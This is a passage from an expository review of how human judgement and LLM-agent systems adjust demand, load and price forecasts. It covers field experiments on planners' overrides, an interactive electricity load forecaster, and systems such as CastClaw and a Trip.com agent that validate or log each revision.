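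The timing may also matter, because the analysis uses only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Past sales may then have been an unusually poor guide to demand, which could have made human knowledge more valuable than usual for some products and less valuable for others.

### When a less accurate forecast earns more

At the retailer in the study of four companies, planners' increases to the software's forecasts doubled the average error, and 83% of the increases were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would meet all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting sales. If the software forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550 to avoid running out.

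An example shows why this can be sensible. A shop earns €10 on each unit it sells and loses €2 on each unit left over at the end of the week. Demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 units.

| Stock | Profit if demand is 80 | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 120 | Average profit | Average gap between stock and demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €760 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €920 | 13.3 units |
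| 120 | €720 | €960 | €1,200 | €960 | 20 units |

As a forecast of demand, 120 is worse than 100. As a stock level, it earns €40 more a week, because running out costs the shop five times as much per unit as having something left over. The best level depends on these two costs. In the standard formula, the shop should hold enough stock to meet all demand in this share of weeks:

profit per sale / (profit per sale + loss per leftover unit) = 10 / (10 + 2) = 83%

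A stock of 100 meets all demand in only two weeks out of three, so the shop should order more. If each leftover unit cost €8, as it might with fresh food, the target share of weeks in which stock meets all demand would fall to 56%, and 100 would be the better choice.

The retailer's planners had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was acceptable, and they called their numbers forecasts. A colleague could easily mistake 550 for the expected level of sales. The same kind of error can occur when software adds its own safety margin to every forecast. In the example, if the planner enters 120 and the software adds another 20, the stock is 140 and average profit falls back to €920, which cancels the gain from the first margin.

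Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first and allowing for the costs of error in a separate step. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report that Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov found that forecasters tend to overestimate sales because they fail to separate sales forecasts from demand plans.

### Merchants who raised profit

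Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele measured the effect of overrides on profit at a chain of spare-parts shops. The chain managed its stock with an algorithm that used demand forecasts, which its 24 merchants could override. The researchers randomly divided 17,476 products into two groups, one in which the merchants could override forecasts and one in which the algorithm ran without human intervention. The groups were similar in profit margins, earlier stock levels, supplier size and the share of products with growing sales.

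*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average. The merchants changed about four in five forecasts for established products, by an average of 13% to 17%.

To explain when overrides raised profit, the researchers looked at merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. They expected merchants to have more motivation to get a forecast right when a product earned a lot, more opportunity to improve it when the product's sales were growing, and more ability when the product came from a large supplier. As expected, overrides raised profit more for all three kinds of product. The figures for growing products come from a small group, only 521 of the 17,476.

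Overrides clearly raised profit only for the top 30% of products, ranked by the previous year's gross margin (units sold times the profit on each unit). They lowered profit for products between the 20th and 40th percentiles. The researchers calculated that allowing overrides only for the top 30% would have produced about 107% of the total gain from allowing them for all products. But they chose this cut-off using the experiment's own results, so it may do less well next time.

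### Whether the merchants knew something

The merchants also made forecasts more accurate overall, and the researchers worked out how. Let e be the algorithm's forecast minus true demand, and a the merchant's change. The error after the change is e + a, and its variance, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, is

var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a)

The covariance, cov(e, a), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes also add their own variance, var(a), so they reduce the total variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(a).

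In the experiment, var(a) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. The overrides therefore changed the variance of the error by

2,361 − 2 × 2,065 = −1,769

The merchants could tell, to some extent, which forecasts were too high and which were too low. Their average change was only 0.32, so they did not simply shift all the forecasts up or down. If the covariance had been half as strong, changes of the same size would have increased the variance by about 300. People can have useful information and still make forecasts worse, for example by giving their own opinion the same weight whether or not they know anything special.

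Gains in accuracy and profit did not always go together. For products with growing sales, overrides reduced the mean squared error from 5.98 to 2.35 and raised profit. Overrides raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small suppliers, but in both groups the improvement in accuracy was small and could have been due to chance. Forecast errors alone would not have shown this difference in profit.

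The result for growing products seems to conflict with Revilla and colleagues' finding that heavy human involvement made forecasts for new products worse, but growing products are not necessarily new. A merchant may know that a popular machine is reaching the age when a certain part wears out, while a forecaster may know nothing comparable about a shampoo launched last month.

In an earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides reduced profitability by an average of 5.77% (Kesavan and Kushwaha, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, 2020). Overrides raised profit for growth-stage products but lowered it for mature and declining ones. The two experiments' averages may differ because merchants in the later one changed a forecast and left the stock decision to the algorithm, whereas those in the earlier one overrode the decision tool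 itself. Neither experiment compared the two arrangements. The later experiment's 4.92% gain is therefore good evidence that overrides can raise profit, but it does not reliably predict their effect at another company.

### Using only part of the planner's judgement

A company can look for a rule that keeps the changes likely to help. Fildes and Goodwin considered what would have happened if the manufacturers had let planners lower forecasts but never raise them. The figures in the table allow a rough calculation. Increases added 10.5 percentage points to the MAPE of 4,013 forecasts, and cuts removed 20.3 points from that of 3,392. Over all 7,405 changed forecasts, the average improvement was

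(3,392 × 20.3 − 4,013 × 10.5) / 7,405 = 3.6 points

Without the increases, it would have been

(3,392 × 20.3) / 7,405 = 9.3 points

Fildes and Goodwin put the improvement at over 20 points, but this seems to be the average for the lowered forecasts alone. Even 9.3 points probably overstates the benefit, since MAPE favours low forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin consider a ban on increases unrealistic for most companies. A planner who knows about a large promotion needs some way to pass that information on, or the shop will run out of stock.

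van der Staak, Basten and colleagues (2025), in *Light-touch forecasting*, propose a less drastic rule. In two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, they found that planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and at judging the size of cuts, but bad at judging the size of increases. Their method uses planners' directions and the size of their cuts, but not the size of their increases.

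Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. A planner lowers the first forecast to 70 because a customer has cancelled an order, and the method keeps this number. The planner raises the second to 160 because of a promotion. Here the method keeps the direction of the change but replaces its size. For instance, if similar promotions have raised sales by 25 on average, the company could use 125. This resembles human-guided learning, in which people mark an event and an algorithm estimates its effect.

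Light-touch forecasting was about as accurate as more traditional methods, so its main benefit is less work for planners. In an online experiment, it cut planning time by 38% compared with ordinary judgemental forecasting. The saving at a real company could be larger or smaller, because planners there also spend time gathering information and discussing it in meetings.

The method depends on planners getting the direction right. They did in the two case studies, but at the retailer studied by Fildes and colleagues, about half of the increases should have been cuts or no change. Making such increases smaller would limit the damage, but they would still be mistakes. A company would need to check how often its own planners get the direction right before adopting the method.

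### Supervisors who choose between two forecasts

A company can also have a second person review each change. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) studies a setting in which an AI system makes a demand forecast, a planner accepts or revises it, and a supervisor decides whether to use the original or the revision. A supervisor who knows no more about the product than the planner can still improve the final forecast by recognising which kinds of revision usually help.

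In the first of two experiments, the researchers told supervisors the overall probability that a revision would improve the forecast. They found evidence that supervisors were too optimistic and that their decisions stayed too close to an average. In the second, they broke the probabilities down by the direction and size of the revision. For example, a supervisor might learn that 75% of large cuts help but only 40% of small increases do, rather than that 55% of all revisions help.

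When the gaps between the probabilities were wide, supervisors used the guidance more if it was also more detailed. Wider gaps alone did not increase their use of it. Using the guidance more improves the forecasts only if the guidance is good.

A probability of improvement can itself mislead, because it ignores the size of the gains and losses. Suppose that six in ten revisions of a certain kind reduce the error by 5 units and the other four increase it by 20. A supervisor who accepts them all will usually be right, but will increase the average error by

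0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5 units

The manufacturers' upward revisions to forecasts carried a similar risk, because they reduced the median error but raised the average. Supervisors would do better to track the average change in error for each kind of revision, or its effect on profit.

Software can replace a supervisor who considers only the direction and size of a change. A supervisor is useful when they ask why the planner made the change and check the answer, for instance by calling the marketing department to confirm that a promotion is going ahead. Over time, recorded reasons would also show which kinds of information lead to good revisions, whether the revisions come from a planner or from an LLM agent that proposes business adjustments. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so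 effectively.

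## An electricity load forecaster that takes instructions at every stage

A research system from 2025 uses LLM agents to forecast electricity load, the demand on a power grid. Users can give it plain-language instructions while it prepares the data, searches for a model and delivers the result, whereas most planners in the company studies could only change the number in a finished forecast. The system's developers wanted grid operators without AI expertise to be able to use advanced forecasting models and add their knowledge of local conditions.

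### Five agents and one instruction

The system has five agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the experiments. The Task Manager receives the user's messages and passes instructions to the other agents. The Preparation Assistant handles the data. The Model Manager plans the search for a good forecasting model, and the Model Developer trains and tests the candidates. The Deployment Operator runs the winning model on new data and applies the user's final changes.

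Suppose the user has seen promising results from a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects patterns in short stretches of data. They type "try more CNNs, but keep the learning rate below 0.001". The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network.

The Task Manager interprets the message and forwards it to the Model Manager, which also has a summary of the trials so far, including the number of tests for each type of model, the best settings and recent trends. The Model Manager writes out its reasoning, then turns the instruction into specific settings to try. The Model Developer uses these settings to call ready-made functions that build the inputs, train each model and measure its error. The user sees the results as charts, such as a chart of true and predicted load, and can give another instruction or let the search continue.

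The agents don't have to write new training code for each trial, which removes one source of mistakes. But two of them still interpret the instruction before it becomes a setting. If the user meant the limit on the learning rate to apply to the whole search and the Task Manager applies it only to the next few trials, the user may not notice. The developers' experiments did not measure how often the agents interpret instructions correctly.

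### Columns and losses

While the system prepares the data, the user can confirm what each column means. For instance, knowing whether a column called "temp" holds recorded or forecast temperatures can prevent feature leakage.

The user can also define the loss, the number that the search tries to make as small as possible. MAE treats a forecast that is 20 MW too low as just as bad as one that is 20 MW too high. A utility that pays more for shortages than for surpluses may prefer an asymmetric loss. A common form is

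loss = (1/n) × Σ [a × max(yᵢ − ŷᵢ, 0) + b × max(ŷᵢ − yᵢ, 0)]

Here a is the penalty for each megawatt the forecast is too low, and b is the penalty for each megawatt it is too high. Suppose a is 4 and b is 1, and two models forecast two hours in which true demand is 500 and 400 MW.

| Model | Forecasts (MW) | Misses (MW) | MAE | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 and 410 | 20 too low, 10 too high | 15 | (4 × 20 + 1 × 10) / 2 = 45 |
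| B | 515 and 420 | 15 too high, 20 too high | 17.5 | (1 × 15 + 1 × 20) / 2 = 17.5 |

A search that uses MAE will choose model A, while one that uses the asymmetric loss will choose model B.

Under this loss, the best forecast is the level that demand stays below in a / (a + b) of cases, here 80%. This is the same formula as for the shop's stock, with the same risk of adding a safety margin twice.

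A custom loss has an advantage over raising the final forecasts by hand, because the search uses it to score every candidate on past data. But if each candidate model is still trained to minimise an ordinary symmetric error, the search can only pick the one whose forecasts happen to be high. The developers used mean absolute error in their search experiments, so those results don't show how well custom losses work.

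### How the search works

The system can choose among seven types of model, from linear regression to several kinds of neural network. Each type has its own settings and possible inputs. For a CNN, five of the choices are the number of layers, the width of the filters, the way the calendar is represented, and the spacing and length of the load history. These alone allow 3 × 5 × 4 × 7 × 24 = 10,080 combinations, too many to try in practice because each one requires training a model.

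Bayesian optimisation is a way to find good settings in relatively few trials. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop with two main components. A surrogate model uses the trials so far to predict how well untested settings will do and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition function then uses these predictions and uncertainties to choose what to test next. It has to balance testing settings that already look good (exploitation) with testing settings about which little is known (exploration).

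One simple acquisition function gives each candidate the score

score = predicted error − k × uncertainty

and tests the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose the surrogate predicts an error of 72 for one candidate, with an uncertainty of 1, and an error of 74 for another, with an uncertainty of 5. If k is 1, the scores are 71 and 69, so the search tests the second candidate even though it expects a larger error. If k is 0.25, the scores are 71.75 and 72.75, and the search tests the first.

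The load forecaster starts with randomly chosen settings, then works in batches of ten trials. Before each batch, the user can set priorities or limits for those ten trials, or name exact settings to test. They can also prune the search, which removes options from all later trials. The acquisition function is used to pick a batch that fits this guidance. The system then trains and tests the ten models and updates the surrogate with the results before the next batch. If the user has no instructions, the Model Manager decides whether to spread the next trials more evenly across model types or leave the choice to the optimiser.

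A mistake in pruning can last longer than a mistake in setting priorities. If the user favours the wrong type of model for one batch, the search wastes ten trials. If they prune the type that would have performed best, the search excludes it until they reverse the decision.

A gentler way to use an expert's knowledge is to encode it as a prior, a method that *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. The prior steers the search towards promising settings but can leave the others available. *HapBO* (2026) turns experts' plain-language beliefs into guidance for a search. In one experiment, a misleading belief slowed the search at first, but the search later recovered much of the lost ground. This protection against mistaken beliefs also leaves experts with less control. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative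 Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) points out that when knowledge only changes the weights in the acquisition function, experts have no guarantee that the search will test the settings they want.

### What the user did when the search stalled

The developers tested how well the system forecast load 24 hours ahead on two hourly datasets. One came from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) and covered 2013 and 2014. The other came from Guangdong province in China and covered 2022 and 2023. The developers compared the interactive search with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which ran without a user or LLM agents.

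| Data | Result | Automated search | Interactive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014 | MAE | 73.41 | 68.23 |
| GEFCom2014 | MAPE | 2.24% | 2.06% |
| GEFCom2014 | Trials needed to reach the best result | 221 | 183 |
| Guangdong | MAE | 2,119.88 | 1,966.96 |
| Guangdong | MAPE | 3.08% | 2.96% |
| Guangdong | Trials needed to reach the best result | 218 | 165 |

With the interactive search, MAE was about 7% lower on both datasets. MAPE was about 8% lower on the GEFCom2014 data but only 4% lower on the Guangdong data.

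The developers describe one search of each kind on the GEFCom2014 data. In the automated search, a linear model happened to do well early, so the optimiser concentrated on linear models and made little progress until about trial 150. It then found a better candidate that used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and switched to that method but improved only slowly.

The interactive search settled on XGBoost early and soon stalled as well. At about trial 60, the user noticed that accuracy had stopped improving and asked for more trials of three types of neural network that the search had neglected. After ten batches, the user prioritized CNNs while continuing a few trials of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simpler type of network.

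By about trial 150, the CNNs had beaten the automated search but had stopped improving, and the latest trials barely differed in their settings. The user moved most of the search to MLPs, which produced a large improvement in the final rounds. During the search, they also kept the CNNs' learning rate below 0.001 and excluded two of the four ways to give an MLP calendar information.

Pruning could also have made this search worse. At trial 60, MLPs had produced only moderate results. If the user had excluded them then to save time, the search would have lost the type of model that eventually performed best.

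### Whether the user caused the improvement

The automated search results are averages of five runs. The developers don't report the number of interactive runs or how much the results varied between runs. If the five automated runs on the GEFCom2014 data had produced errors of 68, 71, 73, 76 and 79, their average would be 73.4, but the best of them would still beat a single interactive run at 68.23. A similar gain on a second dataset makes luck a less likely explanation, but the individual results would make this easier to judge.

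The two searches that the developers describe in detail also had different leading models early on. The automated search got stuck on linear models, but the interactive one did not. A fairer test would start both searches from the same random trials, then score the two winning models on days that neither search had used.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the interactive search had a user and a Model Manager and the automated search had neither. There is no test of the interactive system with a user who gives no instructions, which would help separate their effects. The Model Manager's default strategy already includes checking whether the search has neglected some types of model, which is what the user did at trial 60.

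Research on similar searches suggests that an LLM could account for some of the gain. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared ways to choose settings for training small language models. Classical optimisers consistently beat LLM agents, but a combination that used an LLM for only 30% of the trials did best. That study tested a single task, so the same combination might not do best in load forecasting.

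An apparent benefit can also have a simpler cause. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) gave LLM and classical searches equal budgets on tabular data. It attributes the LLM's head start to a default configuration that a classical search could use too. For the load forecaster, a fixed rule might have been enough, such as giving neglected model types a batch of trials whenever the error hasn't improved for three batches.

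People can help a search when they know something about the answer. In an experiment in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022), students saw plots of mathematical functions for two minutes, long enough to remember the general shape. A search for the best point guided by the students' preferences then progressed much faster than standard Bayesian optimisation. However, an engineer choosing a forecasting model has no such picture of the answer.

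The load forecaster's developers don't identify their user either. The user knew which learning rates suit a CNN and which calendar encodings suit an MLP. An operator with 20 years in a control room may not have this knowledge of machine learning. The developers say that the interactive search suits people with a basic understanding of AI, and that others can let it run automatically. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that this kind of system helps operators use their knowledge of the grid to find a better model. No follow-up with working operators seems to have appeared.

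### Four ways to change the final forecast

Operators' own knowledge is more obviously useful after the search, when the Deployment Operator shows them the forecast. They can then ask for four kinds of adjustment.

| Adjustment | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | Replace the forecast for chosen hours | Set 6 pm to 500 MW |
| Time-based scaling | Multiply the forecasts in a chosen period by 1 + λ | With λ = −0.10 after 3 pm, 500 becomes 450 |
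| Load-based scaling | Multiply a forecast by 1 + λ if it reaches a threshold | With λ = 0.05 from 550 MW, 600 becomes 630 and 500 stays the same |
| Scaling by an outside variable | Multiply a forecast by 1 + λ if, for example, the temperature reaches a threshold | With λ = 0.05 from 35°C, 500 becomes 525 on a hot afternoon |

An override or a time-based change suits a single event. The two threshold rules are meant for a model that repeatedly makes the same error in the same conditions, such as forecasting too little demand in hot weather. These rules can create odd jumps. In the load-based scaling example, a forecast of 549 MW is unchanged, but a forecast of 550 MW becomes 577.5 MW.

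A threshold rule is also easier to check than a one-off override, since an analyst can apply it to every past hot day and see whether it would have reduced the error. The developers don't describe running this check before an adjustment takes effect, although some later systems run one.

### A holiday and a typhoon

The developers illustrate these adjustments with two days. The first is Memorial Day, a US public holiday, which fell on 26 May in 2014. The GEFCom2014 data don't include holidays, so the model forecast demand for an ordinary Monday, which was too high during the day. The developers show that cutting the forecast by 10% after 6 am brings it closer to the true load, but they don't say by how much.

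A holiday is a poor example of something only a person can know, because calendars list it. With a column that marks holidays, the model could learn their effect from earlier years and apply it to later years. The 10% cut corrects only one day, so someone has to remember to make a similar change on the next holiday. A more useful test would compare the user's adjustment with the forecast of a model that has the holiday column.

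The second day is 1 September 2023, when Typhoon Saola disrupted activity in Guangdong from about 15:00. The model had weather data but did not predict how far demand would drop. Lowering the forecast by 10% after 15:00 reduced MAPE from 6.99% to 3.28%.

This example is more convincing, since a model may have seen few similar storms. But the user had to get both the timing and the size of the change right. A 10% cut brings the forecast closer to true demand only if that demand is below 95% of the original forecast. If the storm had arrived at 9 pm and the original forecasts until then had been accurate, the same cut would have made six hours of forecasts 10% too low.

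The developers made these adjustments after both days had passed, when the true load was already in their data. They don't say whether the user chose the 10% and the starting hour before seeing the true load. They present the days as examples of why human input matters, but don't report how many other days they tried or whether any adjustments made the forecast worse. The two cases therefore show that a simple change can correct a large error, but not how often an operator would choose the right change a day ahead.

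In a stronger test, the researchers would list all the holidays and severe storms in the data beforehand. The user would adjust each forecast using only information available the day before, and the researchers would score every adjustment. The list would also need events that raise demand, such as heatwaves, because both published adjustments are cuts and company planners have usually been better at cutting forecasts than at raising them.

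### Agents that read about events themselves

An operator may not need to type in news that has already appeared online. In *News-Driven Load Forecasting*, Wang and Gu use an LLM agent to select relevant news for a load forecast. They report that their method was more accurate than all the models they compared it with.

In *ElecLoad* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the language model produces the forecast numbers itself, and no person adjusts them. The main agent reads notices that were available at the time of the forecast and works out which events matter, when they will affect demand, and whether their effects overlap. It then forecasts the whole period at once or splits it into as many as four segments for separate agents to forecast. It reviews the segments and can send them back for up to two revisions in total.

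Zhang and colleagues used data from PJM, an electricity grid in the eastern United States, to compare ElecLoad with a version that did not receive event descriptions. They measured accuracy by the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which is the total size of the forecast errors divided by total demand.

| Events in the forecast period | WAPE without descriptions | WAPE with descriptions |
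|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41% | 2.63% |
| One relevant event | 3.57% | 3.12% |
| Several relevant events | 4.63% | 3.69% |
| Only irrelevant events | 3.83% | 3.26% |

The descriptions helped most when several events affected demand. But they also reduced the error when none of the events was relevant, so knowledge of the events can't explain the whole benefit. ElecLoad was less successful on two grids that were not in its training data. For day-ahead forecasts in Texas, its WAPE was 4.33%, compared with 3.99% for TimesFM-3, a general foundation model for time series.

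Zhang and colleagues also used the GEFCom2014 data, but they forecast four days ahead and added made-up events to many of the cases, so their errors aren't comparable with those of the interactive system. A direct comparison would give an operator and an event-reading agent the same storm warning and score both forecasts. The operator should do better when the news is not public, for instance if the steelworks has told only the utility that it will close for repairs.

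### Trust and running costs

The interactive system's developers suggest that clearer explanations of its forecasts could increase trust, but they did not measure trust or reliance. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more satisfied when they could change a forecast, so it is reasonable to expect the same of this system's users.

Other research suggests the opposite. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people who had to give feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) adds that the effect depends on how subjective the task is. Trust and perceived accuracy may fall because people who look for mistakes to correct notice more of them. An operator who studies charts of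 the model's errors before every batch could also lose trust in the model, and might then change forecasts that didn't need changing.

A complete run, from preparing the data to the final forecast, used 201,534 input tokens and 24,732 output tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At the prices of the time, this cost

201,534 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 + 24,732 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.75

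The Task Manager accounted for $0.28 of this, mainly because it has to reread the whole conversation to keep track of the task. The Model Manager cost $0.24, largely because it writes out its reasoning before each batch.

The 75 cents cover only the language model. A utility would also have to pay for the computers that train about 200 forecasting models, and for the user's time. The best result on the GEFCom2014 data came at trial 183, after about 18 batches. If the user spent five minutes on the charts before each batch, the reviews would take about an hour and a half in total.

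## Two systems that check each revision before it changes the forecast

When the load forecaster's user lowered the demand forecast for the typhoon, nothing tested the change before it took effect. Two systems from 2026 check each revision before applying it, whoever proposed it. CastClaw, from the University of Science and Technology of China, tests whether the revision would have improved forecasts of past periods. A system from the travel company Trip.com checks whether the revision is one of a few permitted kinds of edit.

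### How CastClaw handles a request

*A Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Agent for Industry Time Series Forecasting* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2026 version of CastClaw. Like most such systems, it uses specialised forecasting models to produce the numbers. The LLM agent sets up the task, calls the models and checks their output.

The user describes the target, the period and any limits in plain language. If something essential is missing, CastClaw asks for it instead of filling in a default. It also separates hard requirements from hypotheses. "Demand can't exceed 700 MW, because the line can't carry more" is a requirement that every forecast has to meet. "Demand will be lower while the schools are closed" is a hypothesis for CastClaw to test.

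CastClaw then runs a forecasting model or loads the user's existing forecast. It compares the forecast with recent patterns, the user's requirements and the results of other models. If the forecast has too little support, CastClaw can look up background information, study a similar period, run another model, test a revision or ask the user. It stops when the forecast has enough support, another step is unlikely to help, the budget runs out, or the question needs an expert's judgement.

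CastClaw can't silently overwrite values or hard requirements that the user supplied. A revision that passes the tests can still replace a user's forecast, but CastClaw records the change, along with the source and time of every human intervention. If the user corrects the task itself, for example by changing the period from 24 hours to 48, CastClaw marks the earlier forecasts as out of date and keeps any evidence that still applies.

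### Where CastClaw pauses for a person

CastClaw's *Quick Start* lists three checkpoints. At the start, the user confirms the target, the period, the error measure and the budget. After analysing the data, an agent called the Planner drafts two to four strategies, each with a choice of models, a range of settings and known risks. It then waits for a person to review the strategies, and edit them if necessary, before the experiments begin.

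The last checkpoint comes during the experiments. The agent running them pauses if several rounds bring no improvement, if the results look abnormal, or if its strategy clearly conflicts with what is known about the field. A person then types in feedback, and the run continues from where it paused.

The guide's example settings allow 20 experiments and trigger a pause after five rounds without improvement, so the system can run a quarter of its experiments without progress before anyone is told. Some problems would not trigger this kind of pause. In the broken meter example, validation gave the best score to the forecast closest to a false zero. On data like these, scores could keep improving while the forecasts got worse.

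The guide advises people to step in only when they can change the next strategic decision. They might remove an unsuitable type of model, narrow the range of settings or explain unusual dates. For solar power, it suggests labelling long cloudy periods. This is a sensible use of an expert's time, but removing a type of model early is risky. In the load forecaster's search, the type of model that eventually performed best had looked mediocre at trial 60.

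CastClaw also saves approved strategies in a library for similar tasks, so a reviewer's mistake can affect later runs. To guard against this, it treats anything retrieved from earlier runs as a suggestion and rejects whatever conflicts with the current data.

### Testing a revision on past data

In CastClaw, a revision replaces the current forecast only if it meets the hard requirements and does well enough on a validation period. Because this test uses past days, the revision must include a rule that the system can apply to those days, rather than only a new number for tomorrow.

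Suppose an operator remembers a school holiday when demand was far below the forecast and proposes cutting the 6 pm forecast by 10% whenever schools are closed. The validation period contains three such days.

| Day | True demand (MW) | Forecast | Miss | Forecast after 10% cut | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 460 | 500 | 40 | 450 | 10 |
| B | 500 | 510 | 10 | 459 | 41 |
| C | 520 | 520 | 0 | 468 | 52 |
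| MSE | | | 567 | | 1,495 |

The operator remembered day A correctly, and the rule would have improved that day's forecast. But it would have spoiled two good forecasts and raised the MSE, so the rule fails. A test like this could stop many of the small, habitual changes that made company planners' forecasts worse.

A pass is less informative if the agent has tried many rules. Suppose that a useless rule has an even chance of looking better than the original forecast on a short validation period. If the agent tests five such rules independently, the probability that at least one of them passes is

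1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

CastClaw repeats an action only when the evidence has changed, which prevents some of this, but the agent can still propose one new rule after another. The usual remedy is to score the selected rule on past data that wasn't used to select it.

### The Nord Pool run

Tao and colleagues demonstrate the test on prices from Nord Pool, an electricity market in northern Europe. A user supplied a forecast for the next 24 hours and the previous 168 hours of prices. CastClaw examined the forecast's errors, concluded that relevant background was missing, looked up information about the market and built one adjustment from it.

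The adjustment made the forecast worse on the validation period, so CastClaw rejected it and kept the user's forecast. It stored the rejected version along with the reason for rejecting it.

In this run, the test kept an agent's revision from changing a person's forecast. A run in which the test rejected a user's own correction would be more informative about human oversight, because the user might accept the result or try to override it by entering the number as a hard requirement. The comparison also covers only past days, so it doesn't establish whether the adjustment would have helped on the day the user wanted to forecast.

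### Whether the checks made CastClaw more accurate

Tao and colleagues compared CastClaw with 16 other methods on electricity prices from five markets. They used the first 70% of each dataset for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for the final test. CastClaw had the lowest error in every market. The table compares it with the next-best method in each.

| Market | Reduction in MSE | Reduction in MAE |
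|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| Germany | 30.1% | 20.9% |
| France | 11.4% | 23.5% |
| Nord Pool | 17.7% | 23.5% |
| PJM (eastern United States) | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| Average | 14.9% | 18.6% |

These gains can't be credited to human intervention. Tao and colleagues say that repeated, controlled runs would be needed to test whether the gains are statistically significant and to separate the effects of the checks, tools, users and stopping rules. They leave to future work both user studies and ablations, which remove a component and measure how much worse the system gets.

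Picking a good rival for each market can't explain the gains, because the comparison is already with the rival that did best on the test data. Combining several models might explain some of the gains. TimeCopilot's strong benchmark result came from taking the median of three models' forecasts, and a similar median would be a useful comparison. Tao and colleagues also ran CastClaw on electricity demand in a province of North China from January to June 2026, but only to show that the workflow runs on such data.

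CastClaw's forerunner, AlphaCast (later renamed CastMind), used a language model as the checker. *CastMind* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes in human knowledge through a library of rules, such as "hot weather raises electricity demand". One stage gathers these rules and similar past cases, another writes the forecast, and a third reviews the forecast and its reasoning. The language model carries out all three stages, and no person takes part during the run.

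CastMind's ablations suggest that a reviewing language model is useful but unreliable. The table gives the MSE on two of the datasets.

| Version | Solar power | Nord Pool prices |
|---|---|---|
| Best numerical model alone | 17.956 | 22.180 |
| CastMind without the review | 40.184 | 28.739 |
| CastMind with the review | 13.294 | 27.113 |

On solar power, the unreviewed forecasts had more than twice the error of the best numerical model, but after review they were clearly more accurate than that model. On Nord Pool prices, the review helped only a little. The reviewed forecasts' MSE was still 22% higher than the numerical model's, though their MAE was about 1% lower. A reviewer that looks for gaps in the reasoning can approve a forecast that is less accurate than the one it started from. Comparing the two on past data tests for this directly, which may be why CastClaw includes such a comparison.

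### Trip.com's locked baseline

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. Trip.com can get a baseline forecast from the foundation model TimesFM, but the baseline doesn't account for holidays, promotions or other events, so somebody has to add their effects.

If a language model revises a forecast by writing out a new series of numbers, nobody can easily tell what it changed or why. Liao and colleagues therefore give the agent a table with columns for the date, the actual value, the baseline forecast and the final forecast. The agent can edit only the final forecast, which starts as a copy of the baseline.

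The agent can change that column by multiplying the forecasts for a range of dates, adding an amount to them, clipping them to a set limit, or replacing the values for chosen dates. For long forecasts, it can also apply a list of such edits prepared by helper agents. Before an edit takes effect, the software checks that its dates lie within the forecast period, and it may reject edits that repeat or contradict earlier ones.

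One edit lowered the forecast for the New Year holiday on a domestic air route in China. Its effect on the row for 1 January 2026 was

| Date | Actual | Baseline (locked) | Final before the edit | Final after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Not yet known | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 × 0.60 = 607.5 |

Trip.com rescaled the data before publication, so these are not numbers of tickets.

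### What a revision trace records

Each accepted edit adds an entry to the revision trace. The entry for New Year gives the event, the dates, the type of edit, the reason, the evidence and a confidence of 0.7. The evidence is that demand on 1 January 2025, a holiday, was 807.6, about 60% of the 1,336.5 on 2 January, an ordinary workday.

From this entry, a planner can see that the whole correction depends on two days from one year. The planner can also recover the baseline and, after the holiday, check whether the edit reduced the error. The four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed had no effective records of this kind for their human planners.

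A detailed entry can still contain mistakes. For the days before the 2026 Spring Festival, the trace cites a calendar search that labels 15 to 23 February as workdays before the holiday. The next entry correctly labels the same dates as the holiday. Liao and colleagues may have introduced the error when they shortened the entries for publication, and the demand figures in both entries come from sensible dates. But the checks they describe cover only the dates and form of an edit, so they wouldn't block an edit because its evidence contained a false statement.

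TraceMAS, a system from LG's AI research unit, records the reasons for changes further back in the pipeline. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on crude oil prices in *Traceable Multi-Agent System for Knowledge-Based Forecasting*. The agents read market documents and draw a causal loop diagram, a map of which factors affect which others. For example, a high price may encourage drilling, which increases supply and brings the price back down.

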